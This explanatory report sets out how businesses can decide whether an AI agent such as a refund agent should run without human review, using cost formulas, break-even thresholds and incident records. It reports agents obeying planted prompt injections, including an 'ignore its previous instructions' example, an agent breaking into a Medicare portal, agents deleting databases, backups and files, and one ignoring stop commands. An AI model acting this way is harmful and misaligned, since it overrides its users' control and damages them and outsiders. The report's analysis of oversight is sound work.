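# When an AI agent is reliable enough to run unsupervised

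## The choice between a human, a reviewed agent and an agent alone

An AI agent is software that carries out a task on someone's behalf by choosing and taking a series of actions. Businesses now give agents work that clerks, programmers and analysts used to do, and for each job somebody has to decide whether a person should check what the agent does before it takes effect. That decision is largely about cost. An agent is worth running unchecked when its failures cost less than the checking or human work it replaces. Depending on the job, this can be true of an agent that fails more often than it succeeds, or only of one that gets more than 999 tasks in 1,000 right.

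Customer refunds are a useful example. A customer writes to an online shop to say that her headphones arrived broken and to ask for her money back. Someone has to find the order, confirm that she placed it, read the returns policy, work out what the shop owes, send the payment and tell her. Software companies already sell agents for this. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced such agents on November 30, 2026, as additions to its customer service product.

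The shop can run the job in three ways. A clerk can do all of it, as before. The agent can prepare the refund (the amount, the account and the message to the customer) for a clerk to approve, correct or reject before any money moves. Or the agent can act alone, and the money leaves as soon as the agent issues the payment.

The clerk is also an option, with her own price and error rate, and a shop that looks only at price can choose badly. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, moved much of its customer service to AI and then turned back toward hiring people. Fortune (2025) quoted its chief executive as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna had compared the cost of providing each kind of service but given too little weight to the money it could lose from worse service. It still described itself as "AI-first" at the time,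 so the episode doesn't show that agents are a bad choice.

### What counts as an agent, a task and a step

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks independently, with a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) controlling the workflow. Software that reads a refund request, looks up the order and sends the money fits this definition, but a chatbot that only explains how to apply for a refund does not. OpenAI lists refund approval among the jobs that suit agents because it involves exceptions and judgment that fixed rules handle poorly.

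An agent has instructions and tools as well as a model, and a refund agent's tools would include connections to the order records and the payment system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the surrounding software together. A score for the model alone therefore doesn't show how well the refund agent will do. By the same reasoning, automatic safeguards are part of the agent. If the payment software blocks every refund above $100, or a second model screens the first one's decisions, the shop should measure the agent with those safeguards switched on.

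A task is the whole job, from the customer's request to the finished result. A step is one action or decision within it, and a run is one attempt at the task. Anthropic's example of a refund test has three required steps: verifying the customer's identity, processing a refund of no more than $100, and sending a confirmation.

Whether a run succeeded depends on the state it leaves behind, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence of that. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by announcing that a flight is booked, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. For refunds, Salesforce, the business software company, recommends inspecting the billing system to check that the refund completed and that nothing else changed that should have stayed the same. A run that refunds a customer's headphones but also cancels her other order has failed, even if the agent's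 message about the headphones is polite and accurate.

### What "unsupervised" means

An agent's run is unsupervised if its actions take effect before a person has checked them, and reviewed if a person checks the result before it takes effect. Neither term describes how capable the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have a lot if its task is simple and well bounded.

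One scale of agent autonomy has five levels, defined by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the same five levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

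For a cost comparison a cruder line will do, and it runs between individual actions: either a person checked this one before it took effect or nobody did. With the user as observer, able only to monitor, every run is unsupervised. The approver level is a mixture, because there the agent asks for a green light only in specified risky situations. Suppose the shop's agent pays refunds of up to $100 by itself and asks a clerk about anything larger. The small refunds are then unsupervised runs and the large ones are reviewed runs, and the shop should cost them as two separate jobs. (OpenAI recommends an arrangement of this kind, with human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown.)

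In this report, the checker in a reviewed run is always a person. Feng and colleagues allow their "user" to be an AI system, so one agent could approve another's work. An AI checker may well be worth having, but its running costs and mistakes should be counted with the agent's.

### Checking before, watching during, auditing after

People say that a human is "in the loop" when they mean quite different arrangements, and the differences lie mostly in timing.

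The clerk reviews the refund before the agent issues it, and if she rejects it, the shop has lost a few minutes of work. AWS's security guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes this arrangement for high-risk actions. The agent pauses, and a reviewer with enough information to judge the case decides within a set time.

In live monitoring, a supervisor watches the agent while it issues refunds and can stop it if the amounts look odd. Stopping it may prevent the next 200 bad refunds, but the payment that made her suspicious has already gone out.

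An audit takes place after the agent has made its payments. For example, an experienced employee might read some of the week's conversations on Friday and compare the payments with the policy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, describes a similar check in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). In its refund example, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews exchanges with customers to check that decisions fit each request and that time limits and amounts are right. The CMA calls this a "review", but the example doesn't require payments to wait for it.

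Only a check before the agent acts counts as review in the cost comparison. Monitoring and auditing still affect the comparison, because they reduce the harm from repeated failures by stopping them early. The CMA imagines an agent that does not always take a shop's extended returns period into account. Each wrong refusal looks like an ordinary refusal, and the customer may not know the policy well enough to object, so the error could continue for months without an audit. An audit in the first week would limit the damage to that week's customers, but the agent would still have made those refusals unsupervised.

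Some arrangements are hard to classify as reviewed or unsupervised. For example, a payment system might hold each refund for an hour before sending it. If a clerk looks at every refund during that hour, the refunds are reviewed. Any refund that goes out without anyone looking at it is unsupervised, no matter how many clerks had access to the queue.

When a business decides which of an agent's actions to review, messages are easier to overlook than payments. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. A clerk approving payments would not have caught the error, because the harmful action was the message itself, which took effect when a customer read it. A shop that reviews its agent's payments but lets it write to customers freely would miss the same kind of error.

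### The quantities behind the choice

Five quantities do most of the work.

The *success rate* is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes correctly, in one attempt unless stated otherwise. If the agent receives 1,000 requests and handles 950 of them correctly, its success rate is 95%. Paying the right customer the wrong amount counts as a failure. Refusing a customer who was entitled to the money also counts, even though no payment was made in error and a quick look at the accounts would show nothing wrong.

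The *failure cost* is the full average cost of a failure that nobody catches in time, including the harm, the cleanup and doing the task again. For a refund, the harm might be a $20 overpayment, the loss of a good customer, or fraud. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account. The failure cost also includes legal exposure. The CMA holds a business responsible for its agent's actions as it would for an employee's, and a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly compensation to customers. Very few wrong refunds will lead to losses near that size, but because the failure cost is an average, a rare, very large loss can account for a good part of it.

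The *cleanup cost* is the part of the failure cost spent on finding, undoing and repairing what the agent did. It is easy to forget, and it often depends on how soon anyone notices the error. Customers complain when a refund is too small but mostly keep quiet when it is too large, so an overpayment is a typical silent failure, a wrong result that looks finished and raises no alarm. Once the shop learns that some of last month's refunds were wrong, an employee has to find them in the records, correct them, and decide whether to ask customers for money back. This can easily take more time than the original refunds did.

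The *review cost* is the cost of having a person check one result. To check a refund, the clerk must open the order, read the customer's message and compare the proposed amount with the policy. If she has to repeat most of the agent's work to be sure of the answer, review will cost nearly as much as having her do the refund herself, so the agent saves the shop very little.

The *catch rate* is the share of failures that a review finds. If the agent gets 50 refunds wrong and the clerk spots 40 of them, her catch rate is 80% and ten wrong refunds go out with her approval. A reviewed run can therefore fail in the same way as an unsupervised one, only less often. The catch rate depends on how much attention the clerk can give each case, and AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. The shop then pays the full cost of review for a low catch rate. It must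 also pay for someone to correct the mistakes she catches, though that is usually cheap while the money is still in the shop's account.

### Why accuracy alone cannot settle it

People usually ask first how accurate an agent is. An agent that sorts incoming mail with 95% accuracy sends 50 of every 1,000 letters to the wrong desk. Whoever receives a misdirected letter can see the mistake and pass it on, which is only a small nuisance, so 95% is accurate enough for most offices.

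If an agent with the same success rate made changes to a live database, which holds the orders, prices and accounts a business runs on, 50 changes in every 1,000 would go wrong. A single bad change might stop the business from selling anything, so the business could not accept that error rate. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a failure this serious, though AI's role in it is disputed. In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week, including six hours in which millions of customers could not check out or see prices. Internal documents pointed to a pattern of incidents involving AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code.

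Two agents that do the same job with the same accuracy can also differ in how much their mistakes cost. Suppose two refund agents each score 95%, but one's mistakes are all overpayments of a few dollars, while the other's are all payments to people who never bought anything. The second would cost the shop far more.

The percentage also depends on what was tested. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) points out that a software benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, usually starts from a well-formed problem and stops when the tests pass, while a company starts earlier, with incomplete requirements, and has to live with the result after release. Refund requests are untidy too. Customers forget their order numbers, describe two problems in one message or ask for something the policy never anticipated, so a score from tidy test cases will tend to overstate how well the agent handles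 real requests.

Task length also matters, because each added step is another chance to fail and an early mistake can spoil later ones. An agent that reliably handles a three-step refund may therefore be a poor choice for a 200-step job, even if each step is no harder.

### The order of the decision

It makes sense to start with the break-even success rate, above which an unsupervised run is cheaper than the alternative, either a clerk or a reviewed agent. To calculate it with a short formula, the shop estimates its failure cost, including cleanup, and then its review cost and catch rate. The review cost and catch rate also help the shop decide which refunds a person should see. For a longer job, the shop must then work out how reliable each step has to be for the whole task to exceed the break-even rate, allowing for errors that spread from one step to the next.

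Looking at what agents currently achieve, and testing the one on offer against the shop's own cases, is useful only after that. If the agent falls short, the shop can still change the work around it by adding automatic checks, retries and a way to undo mistakes, which may raise the success rate or reduce the losses from failures. It can also hand over some steps and leave the rest to its clerks. Before handing over any work, the shop should ask who would bear the loss from a wrong refund, because it may be the customer, whose losses don't appear in the shop's accounts.

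## Calculate the break-even success rate

To find its break-even success rate, the shop calculates the average cost of a refund under each arrangement, then finds the success rate at which two arrangements cost the same. If an agent fails on 5% of refunds and each failure costs $200, failures add an average of $10 to the cost of a refund.

### What each arrangement costs

The calculation needs eight numbers. Four are already familiar: the success rate *p*, the failure cost *L*, the review cost *r* and the catch rate *d*. The others are *a*, the cost of running the agent on one task; *h*, the cost of having the clerk do it; *q*, the share of tasks the clerk gets wrong; and *f*, the fix cost, which is the cost of putting right a failure that the reviewer caught in time. The average cost of one task is then:

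- agent alone: *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*
- agent with review: *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)(*df* + (1 − *d*)*L*)
- clerk: *h* + *qL*

When the agent works alone, a share 1 − *p* of its runs fail, and each failure costs *L*. With review, the shop pays *r* on every run, and each failure costs *f* if the reviewer catches it and *L* if she doesn't.

The clerk's mistakes also cost *L* each in this version. This is a simplification, because agents and people tend to make different kinds of mistakes. If the shop knows that one kind costs more, it should use a separate failure cost for each.

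### The two thresholds

The agent's running cost is the same with and without review, so it drops out of that comparison. The agent alone is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *r* + (1 − *p*)(*df* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

and collecting the terms in 1 − *p* leaves

(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *f*) < *r*

The left side is what review saves on an average task: the share of runs that fail, times the share of failures caught, times the saving on each catch. If that is less than the price of a review, the shop should stop reviewing. Solving for *p* gives the **review threshold**:

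*p* > 1 − *r* / (*d*(*L* − *f*))

The comparison with the clerk is simpler. The agent alone is cheaper when *a* + (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *h* + *qL*, which gives the **clerk threshold**:

*p* > 1 − (*h* − *a* + *qL*) / *L*

Running the agent unsupervised is the cheapest choice only if its success rate is above both.

Either threshold can be negative, which means that any success rate is high enough. If *r* is larger than *d*(*L* − *f*), for example, a review costs more than it could save even if the agent always failed. The review formula also assumes that *L* is larger than *f*, because there is no reason to look for errors if fixing one costs as much as leaving it in place.

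### One job at three failure costs

Suppose the agent costs $1 a run, while the clerk costs $40 a task and gets 2% of tasks wrong. A review costs $5 and catches 80% of failures. A caught failure costs $20 to fix, and an uncaught one costs $200.

Each failure the reviewer catches saves the shop $180. The reviewer catches four failures in five, so review saves an average of $144 per failed run. At $5 per review, it pays for itself only if more than 3.5% of runs fail, so the review threshold is a 96.5% success rate. The clerk costs $44 including her mistakes, which is $43 more than a run of the agent. The agent's failures would cancel out that $43 saving at a failure rate of 21.5%, so the clerk threshold is 78.5%.

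At a 95% success rate, the agent costs $11 a task without review and $8.80 with it, so the shop should keep the reviewer. At 98%, the agent costs $5 a task without review and $7.12 with it, so the shop should let it work alone.

A shop that compared the unsupervised agent only with the clerk would choose the wrong option over a wide range of success rates. An agent that succeeds on 85% of tasks costs $31 a task working alone, which is less than the clerk's $44, but the same agent with review costs $14.40.

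The thresholds change a great deal if the failure cost changes and everything else stays the same:

| Failure cost | Review threshold | Clerk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 37.5% | any success rate |
| $200 | 96.5% | 78.5% |
| $20,000 | 99.97% | 97.8% |

If a failure costs $30, an agent that fails six times in ten is still cheaper unchecked, because a review costs $5 and catching a failure saves only $10. Even an agent that failed every time would cost less than the clerk, at $31 a task compared with her $40.60. A manager should be suspicious of this result, because it implies that the shop has been paying a clerk $40 to prevent a $30 loss. Either the work was never worth her time or the shop has left something out of the failure cost.

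If a failure costs $20,000, the shop can tolerate about one failure in 3,200 unsupervised runs. The clerk threshold is much lower, just under her own 98% accuracy, because the difference in running costs is small compared with the cost of a failure. But that threshold is a poor test, because no sensible business would leave her work unchecked either when her mistakes alone cost $400 a task. If a colleague checked her work at the same price and with the same catch rate, the total cost per task would fall from $440 to about $125, and an agent working alone would need a success rate of 99.4% to beat that.

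The review threshold is higher than the clerk threshold in all three rows of the table, but it can be lower. If a proper check takes nearly as long as the job and costs $35, for example, the review threshold for the $200 failure falls to 75.7%, below the clerk threshold of 78.5%. Review is then not the cheapest option at any success rate, and the shop has to choose between the clerk and the agent working alone.

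### Which input moves the answer most

Halving or doubling one input at a time, starting from the $200 case, moves the review threshold as follows:

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cost ($200) | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Review cost ($5) | 98.3% | 93.1% |
| Catch rate (80%) | 93.1% | 97.2% (at its maximum, 100%) |
| Fix cost ($20) | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Running cost, clerk's cost, clerk's error rate | no change | no change |

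Changing the failure cost, review cost or catch rate by the same percentage moves the break-even success rate by about the same amount. In practice, the failure cost matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. The shop can time a few dozen reviews and know its review cost to within a dollar or so, but its estimate of the failure cost could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Halving the failure cost moves the clerk threshold to 59%, and doubling it moves the threshold to 88%.

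If the failure cost is very uncertain, it helps to run the calculation backward. For a known success rate, the agent should work alone only if the failure cost is below *f* + *r* / (*d*(1 − *p*)). For a 95% agent at the prices above, that is $145. The manager then doesn't have to say exactly what a failure costs, only whether it is more or less than $145, which is often obvious. (Against the clerk, the same agent breaks even at a failure cost of $1,300.)

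### An old rule from factory inspection

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they decide whether to inspect the parts they buy. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming recommends inspecting every part or none. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the extra cost of a bad part that gets built into the product. If the share of bad parts is below that ratio, it should inspect none, and if the share is above, it should inspect them all.

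The buyer should inspect either all the parts or none, because each inspection costs the same and, when the buyer can't tell the parts apart beforehand, saves the same on average. The review threshold adds the catch rate, *d*, to this rule. When *d* is 1, the agent should work alone if its failure rate is below *r* / (*L* − *f*), which is Deming's ratio.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, which the engineer in charge thought was the careful choice. Only one or two circuits in 10,000 were bad, and replacing a bad one later cost 100 times as much as a test. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1 in 100, so nearly all the money spent on it was wasted. Deming put the loss at nearly 30 cents a circuit, or about $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, close to 10% of the cost of making the set.

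A company that bought coated rods was in the opposite position. About 1% were bad and each bad one cost $15 later, so skipping inspection cost an average of 15 cents a rod. Inspecting every rod cost about 7 cents each.

A third example shows how little the choice matters close to the threshold. Testing an engine would cost a carmaker $20, and each bad engine that reached the next stage would cost an extra $960, so testing would break even if 1 engine in 48, or about 2.1%, was bad. Deming advised the carmaker to keep testing if 2% failed. That rate is slightly below break-even by his own formula, but testing would lose only 80 cents an engine.

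Deming also used an example from banking, supplied by William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company in New York. Checking cost 25 cents a transaction, correcting an error later cost $500, and the staff made at least one error in every 1,000 transactions. The rule gives a break-even error rate of 1 in 2,000, so the bank should check every transaction. But Deming also remarked that a checker finds only half of such errors, or two-thirds at best, and his formula leaves this out. If checkers catch half the errors, the break-even error rate doubles to 1 in 1,000. That is the lowest error rate he assumed for the staff, so the case for checking was much weaker than it looked.

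The all-or-none rule depends on a fairly steady defect rate. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter for quality staff, notes that the rule holds only under certain conditions. Deming told the rod company to keep charting the share of bad rods in each lot. An agent's success rate can change suddenly if its supplier updates the model or the shop rewrites its returns policy. A shop that stops reviewing should keep auditing a sample to catch any drop in the success rate below the threshold.

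### Chow's rule for individual cases

The shop often has some idea which refunds are difficult before anyone checks them. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule, the system should abstain when its expected loss on a case is greater than the cost of abstaining. If an error costs $200 and passing the case to a person costs $5, the system should decide only when its chance of being right is above 97.5%.

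This is the same review threshold, assuming a perfect reviewer and no fix cost, but applied to each case separately. Suppose the 95% agent is right on 99% of easy refunds, which make up 900 of every 1,000, and on 59% of the 100 hard ones. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $8,800, reviewing none costs $11,000, and reviewing only the hard ones costs about $5,600. The shop should therefore let nine-tenths of the agent's work go out unchecked, even though the agent's average success rate is below the threshold.

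The rule works only if the shop can tell hard cases from easy ones. If the agent reports 99% confidence on some refunds but gets only 90% of them right, each of those refunds costs an average of $21 without review, compared with $11.60 with review.

### When one error leads to the next

The calculation so far assumes that a failure on one task doesn't affect any other. This may not hold for agents, which can act on records they got wrong earlier or repeat a mistake until somebody notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page on which someone has planted an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Checking one of the early orders could have prevented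 most of the others, so the check would have been worth far more than the overcharge on a single order.

Their model has the shop choose what share of the agent's actions to leave unsupervised. Call that share *u*. Let *m* be the expected harm from one unsupervised action when errors don't spread, and let *β* measure how strongly they do. (The book writes *a* for the share, *h* for the harm and *c_r* for the review cost *r*.) The average cost of an action, leaving out the agent's running cost, is

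*r*(1 − *u*) + *m* × *u* × (1 + *βu*)

Here *r*(1 − *u*) is the cost of reviews, and the rest is harm. The harm from each unsupervised action grows with *u* because more of the actions around it are also unsupervised. When *β* is 1.5, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is 2.5 times as high if no actions are reviewed as it is if every other action is reviewed.

A small increase in *u* saves review costs at the rate *r* and adds harm at the rate *m* + 2*βmu*. The cheapest share is the one at which these are equal:

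*u*\* = (*r* − *m*) / (2*βm*)

If errors don't spread, *β* is zero and the added harm is always *m*, so Deming's all-or-none rule applies again. If they do spread, the best share of actions to leave unsupervised can fall between none and all. With *β* at 1.5, Darapaneni and colleagues find that an agent should take 8% of its actions unsupervised if its harm per action is 0.8 of the review cost, and none if the harm is greater than the review cost. They give 78% for a low-stakes agent, whose harm they describe as a third of the review cost, but 78% corresponds to a ratio of 0.30. An exact third would give 67%.

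Their conclusion that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread is too strong. In their own formula, *u*\* reaches 1 once *m* falls to *r* / (1 + 2*β*), which is a quarter of the review cost when *β* is 1.5. Below that level, the shop should review nothing.

For the refund agent, review is assumed to remove all harm, so *m* is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a review costs $5, a failure costs $200 and there is no spreading, the agent could work alone at a success rate of 97.5% or higher. With *β* at 1.5, it would need 99.4%. At 99%, the best plan is to review half of the refunds, which costs an average of $4.25 per refund, compared with $5 for reviewing all or none. At 98%, the best plan is to review 92% of them. Reviewing everything instead would add only four cents per refund to the cost, while wrongly dropping review would double it to $10.

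A business may also be unable to use the cheapest share. The law may require a human decision for some actions whatever the cost; Darapaneni and colleagues cite the EU's data protection rules on decisions that have legal effects on a person. Or the shop may have more refunds than its clerks can check, and would then have to hire reviewers or accept extra losses. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore expect a business to set a separate share for each class of action.

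The value of *β* is a guess. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and say that the field first needs to measure harm and propagation in a real deployment. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each as reviewed or not and as correct or harmful, and use the log to calculate the best share. The log would give a rough value for the harm per unsupervised action, but it would not separate *m* from *β* if the shop reviewed the same share throughout. To separate them, the shop would have to vary the share or trace each error to its source.

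### A more general condition

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate the expected loss from a decision by multiplying the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. For a refund, these are 1 − *p*, the share of failures that get past any review, and *L*. The total also includes the cost of running the system and the cost of human oversight. Srivastava and Sah don't commit to a particular formula for how harm grows.

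Let *A* be the level of automation, from 0 to 1. Write *R*(*A*) for the running cost, *O*(*A*) for the cost of oversight and *H*(*A*) for the chance that a failure gets through. The best level satisfies

*R*′(*A*) + *O*′(*A*) + (1 − *p*)*L* × *H*′(*A*) = 0

where the prime mark means the rate of change as *A* rises. In words, the business should go on automating until the next small step adds as much expected loss as it saves in running and oversight costs. If all three quantities change at a constant rate, the two sides generally never balance and the answer is all or none again.

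Srivastava and Sah illustrate the expected loss with an invented lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. Its system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures get through and the expected loss is $1,275 a decision. If human reviewers cut that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225. The reviewers cost $100,000 a month, or $100 a decision, so the lender saves a net $950 a decision. The lender could drop the reviewers only if the system's success rate rose from 97% to about 99.7%, a threshold calculated from these figures with the method above.

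The condition is harder to use than the example suggests, because it is guaranteed to identify the cheapest level only if each of the three curves is straight or bends upward. Each further step toward automation then saves no more than the last and adds at least as much risk. Srivastava and Sah don't specify the shape of the risk curve, and one shape they list, an S-curve, bends both upward and downward. On such a curve, the condition could identify the most expensive level instead.

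Their measure of automation, *A*, is also a problem. It is the largest of three scores: who makes the decision, how hard it is for a person to override it, and how slowly people detect failures. The score for who decides can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is 1 whenever the system decides alone. Every unsupervised agent therefore counts as fully automated, even if someone could stop it within seconds, so *A* can't vary smoothly above 0.5 for such an agent.

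Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate stays the same however much a business automates, but their main case gives some reason to doubt this. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release, and they suggest that its heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. They also infer that the release had a 98% chance of failing, by dividing the loss by 0.9 times an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million. But a single disaster can't show how often releases fail; they would also need to know how many of the firm's earlier releases had gone well.

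## Price a failure, including the cleanup

The $200 failure cost in the worked example was an assumption. To replace it with a figure of its own, the shop can split the cost into parts and price each one from its wage bills, payment logs and complaints. For an average wrong refund, the parts might be:

| Part of the failure cost | How to estimate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redoing the task | The clerk's cost for one refund | $40 |
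| Finding the error | Cost of checking one refund, times the number checked per error found | $25 |
| Undoing it | Time to reverse the payment and correct the order | $15 |
| Repairing later work that relied on it | Time to correct stock records, accounts and messages | $20 |
| The shop's own losses | Money it can't recover, and profit from customers who leave | $30 |
| Harm to outsiders | Customers' lost money and time | $40 |
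| Fines and lawsuits | Chance of a case, times its cost | $30 |

The cleanup cost covers finding, undoing and repairing the failure, and is $60 here. Redoing the refund costs the full $40, whereas fixing a failure caught in review costs only $20, because the reviewer still has the case open and can correct the agent's draft. If the shop compensates a customer for her loss, the shop bears that loss instead, so the money should appear in only one row.

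The cost of finding each error rises as the agent improves. Suppose the shop learns that some of last month's 1,000 refunds were wrong and has to check them all, at $5 each. The $5,000 search finds at most 50 errors with a 95% agent, or at least $100 per error, and at most ten with a 99% agent, or at least $500 per error. The $25 in the table applies only if the records let an employee narrow the search to five refunds per error. If they don't, the search costs as much as reviewing every refund beforehand would have, and the wrong payments have already gone out.

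### Late discovery

Suppose the agent misreads a new returns policy and gets two refunds a day wrong until somebody notices. Cleaning up a wrong refund costs $20 the same day, plus $1 for each day that passes, because the shop reorders stock and closes its accounts using the wrong record. After 10 days there are 20 wrong refunds with an average age of five days, so cleanup costs $500. After 100 days there are 200 with an average age of 50 days, so cleanup costs $14,000, which is 28 times as much for a delay ten times as long.

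With *n* failures a day, a first-day cleanup cost of *c*, a daily increase of *g* and a delay of *t* days, the total is

*nt* × (*c* + *gt*/2)

The failure cost includes only the part in brackets, which is $25 in the first case and $70 in the second, because the extra failures already lower the success rate for as long as the fault lasts. Real costs rise less evenly than this, and may jump when the shop files its tax return or stop rising once nobody uses the record.

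Discovery can be slow even at a company that builds agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a security weakness.

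### Why a crash is often the cheap kind of failure

If the agent stops with an error message before it issues a refund, the clerk takes over. The shop loses $40 and a little time, but has no mistake to find or undo. A silent failure costs far more because the shop goes on as if the refund were right.

An agent with a lower success rate can therefore be cheaper. Suppose two agents each cost $1 a run. One succeeds on 95% of refunds and crashes on the rest, and each crash costs $40, so it costs an average of $3 a refund unsupervised. The other succeeds on 98%, but its failures are all silent and cost $200 each, so it costs an average of $5.

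The mix of failures also affects whether review is worth paying for. The 95% agent in the earlier example cost $11 a refund unsupervised and $8.80 with review, assuming every failure cost $200. If half of its failures were crashes, which don't need review, it would cost $7 unsupervised and $8.28 with review, so the shop should drop the reviewer.

This only works if the agent crashes before any of its actions take effect. If it sends the money but crashes before marking the order as refunded, the clerk who takes over may pay the customer again.

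### What people could see, stop or undo

Public records of agent failures contain many silent ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They started from 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents and picked out 950 candidates by product name, tag and title. They then checked each candidate against news reports and kept those in which an agent in actual use had failed in its dealings with people. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the incidents and agreed well. Six of the 12 kinds bear directly on what a failure costs:

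| What went wrong | All 695 incidents | The 242 in which the agent took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected people or later actions | 152 | 38 |
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| People saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| People could not undo the result or put it right | 42 | 20 |
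| People could not tell what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |

One incident can appear in several rows. In the other 453 incidents, many of them involving chatbots, a person took part at every turn. Wang and colleagues include cases in which a user approved what the agent proposed among the 242, so not all of those were unsupervised runs.

One of the undetected failures was an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. It contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found them only after publication. In another, an agent made by Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

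In some cases people noticed the failure but could not stop it in time. A Meta employee saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

None of these counts gives a failure rate or a price. As Wang and colleagues point out, public collections favor severe cases, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed, so silent failures are probably more common than the table suggests. The collections also don't record whether anyone could reverse the damage or who paid for it. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without any attacker, but it calls for similar caution. Cyera sells security software for AI, and a count of accidents can't give a failure rate without the number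 of runs that went well. A manager can still use the table as a checklist, asking for each action whether anyone would notice it going wrong, have time to stop it, and be able to reverse it.

### Mistakes with no way back

A reversible mistake costs at most what it takes to find and undo it, plus any harm it does in the meantime. An irreversible mistake has no such limit. Its cost depends on what the agent can spend, destroy or disclose, and may still be small. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find inexpensive eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

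PocketOS, which runs software for car rental companies, had a much more expensive failure on April 24, 2026. A coding agent working on a routine task deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The failure was obvious, but it happened too fast for anyone to step in, and the agent had also deleted the backups that would have made it reversible.

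A business can price an outage like this by multiplying its length by the profit lost per hour, then adding the wages of the people who repair it. A shop that makes $200 an hour in gross profit would lose $6,000 over 30 hours before paying anyone to rebuild its records. Agents have also caused outages at much larger companies. Wang and colleagues report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a system while fixing a bug, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

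The work an agent destroys can be worth far more than the task it was doing. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. If an agent can delete files, the repair row of the table should include the cost of recreating them.

### Harm to outsiders, and the courts

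The Medicare breach cost OpenAI no data or money of its own, so a company looking only at its direct losses might have priced it at close to zero. The Australian government had to pay for staff to investigate, including overnight, and then for a taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. It did so even though the prime minister said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The incident shows that a failure can be expensive for people who never chose to use the agent, but it is a poor guide to how often an office agent would do this, because the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

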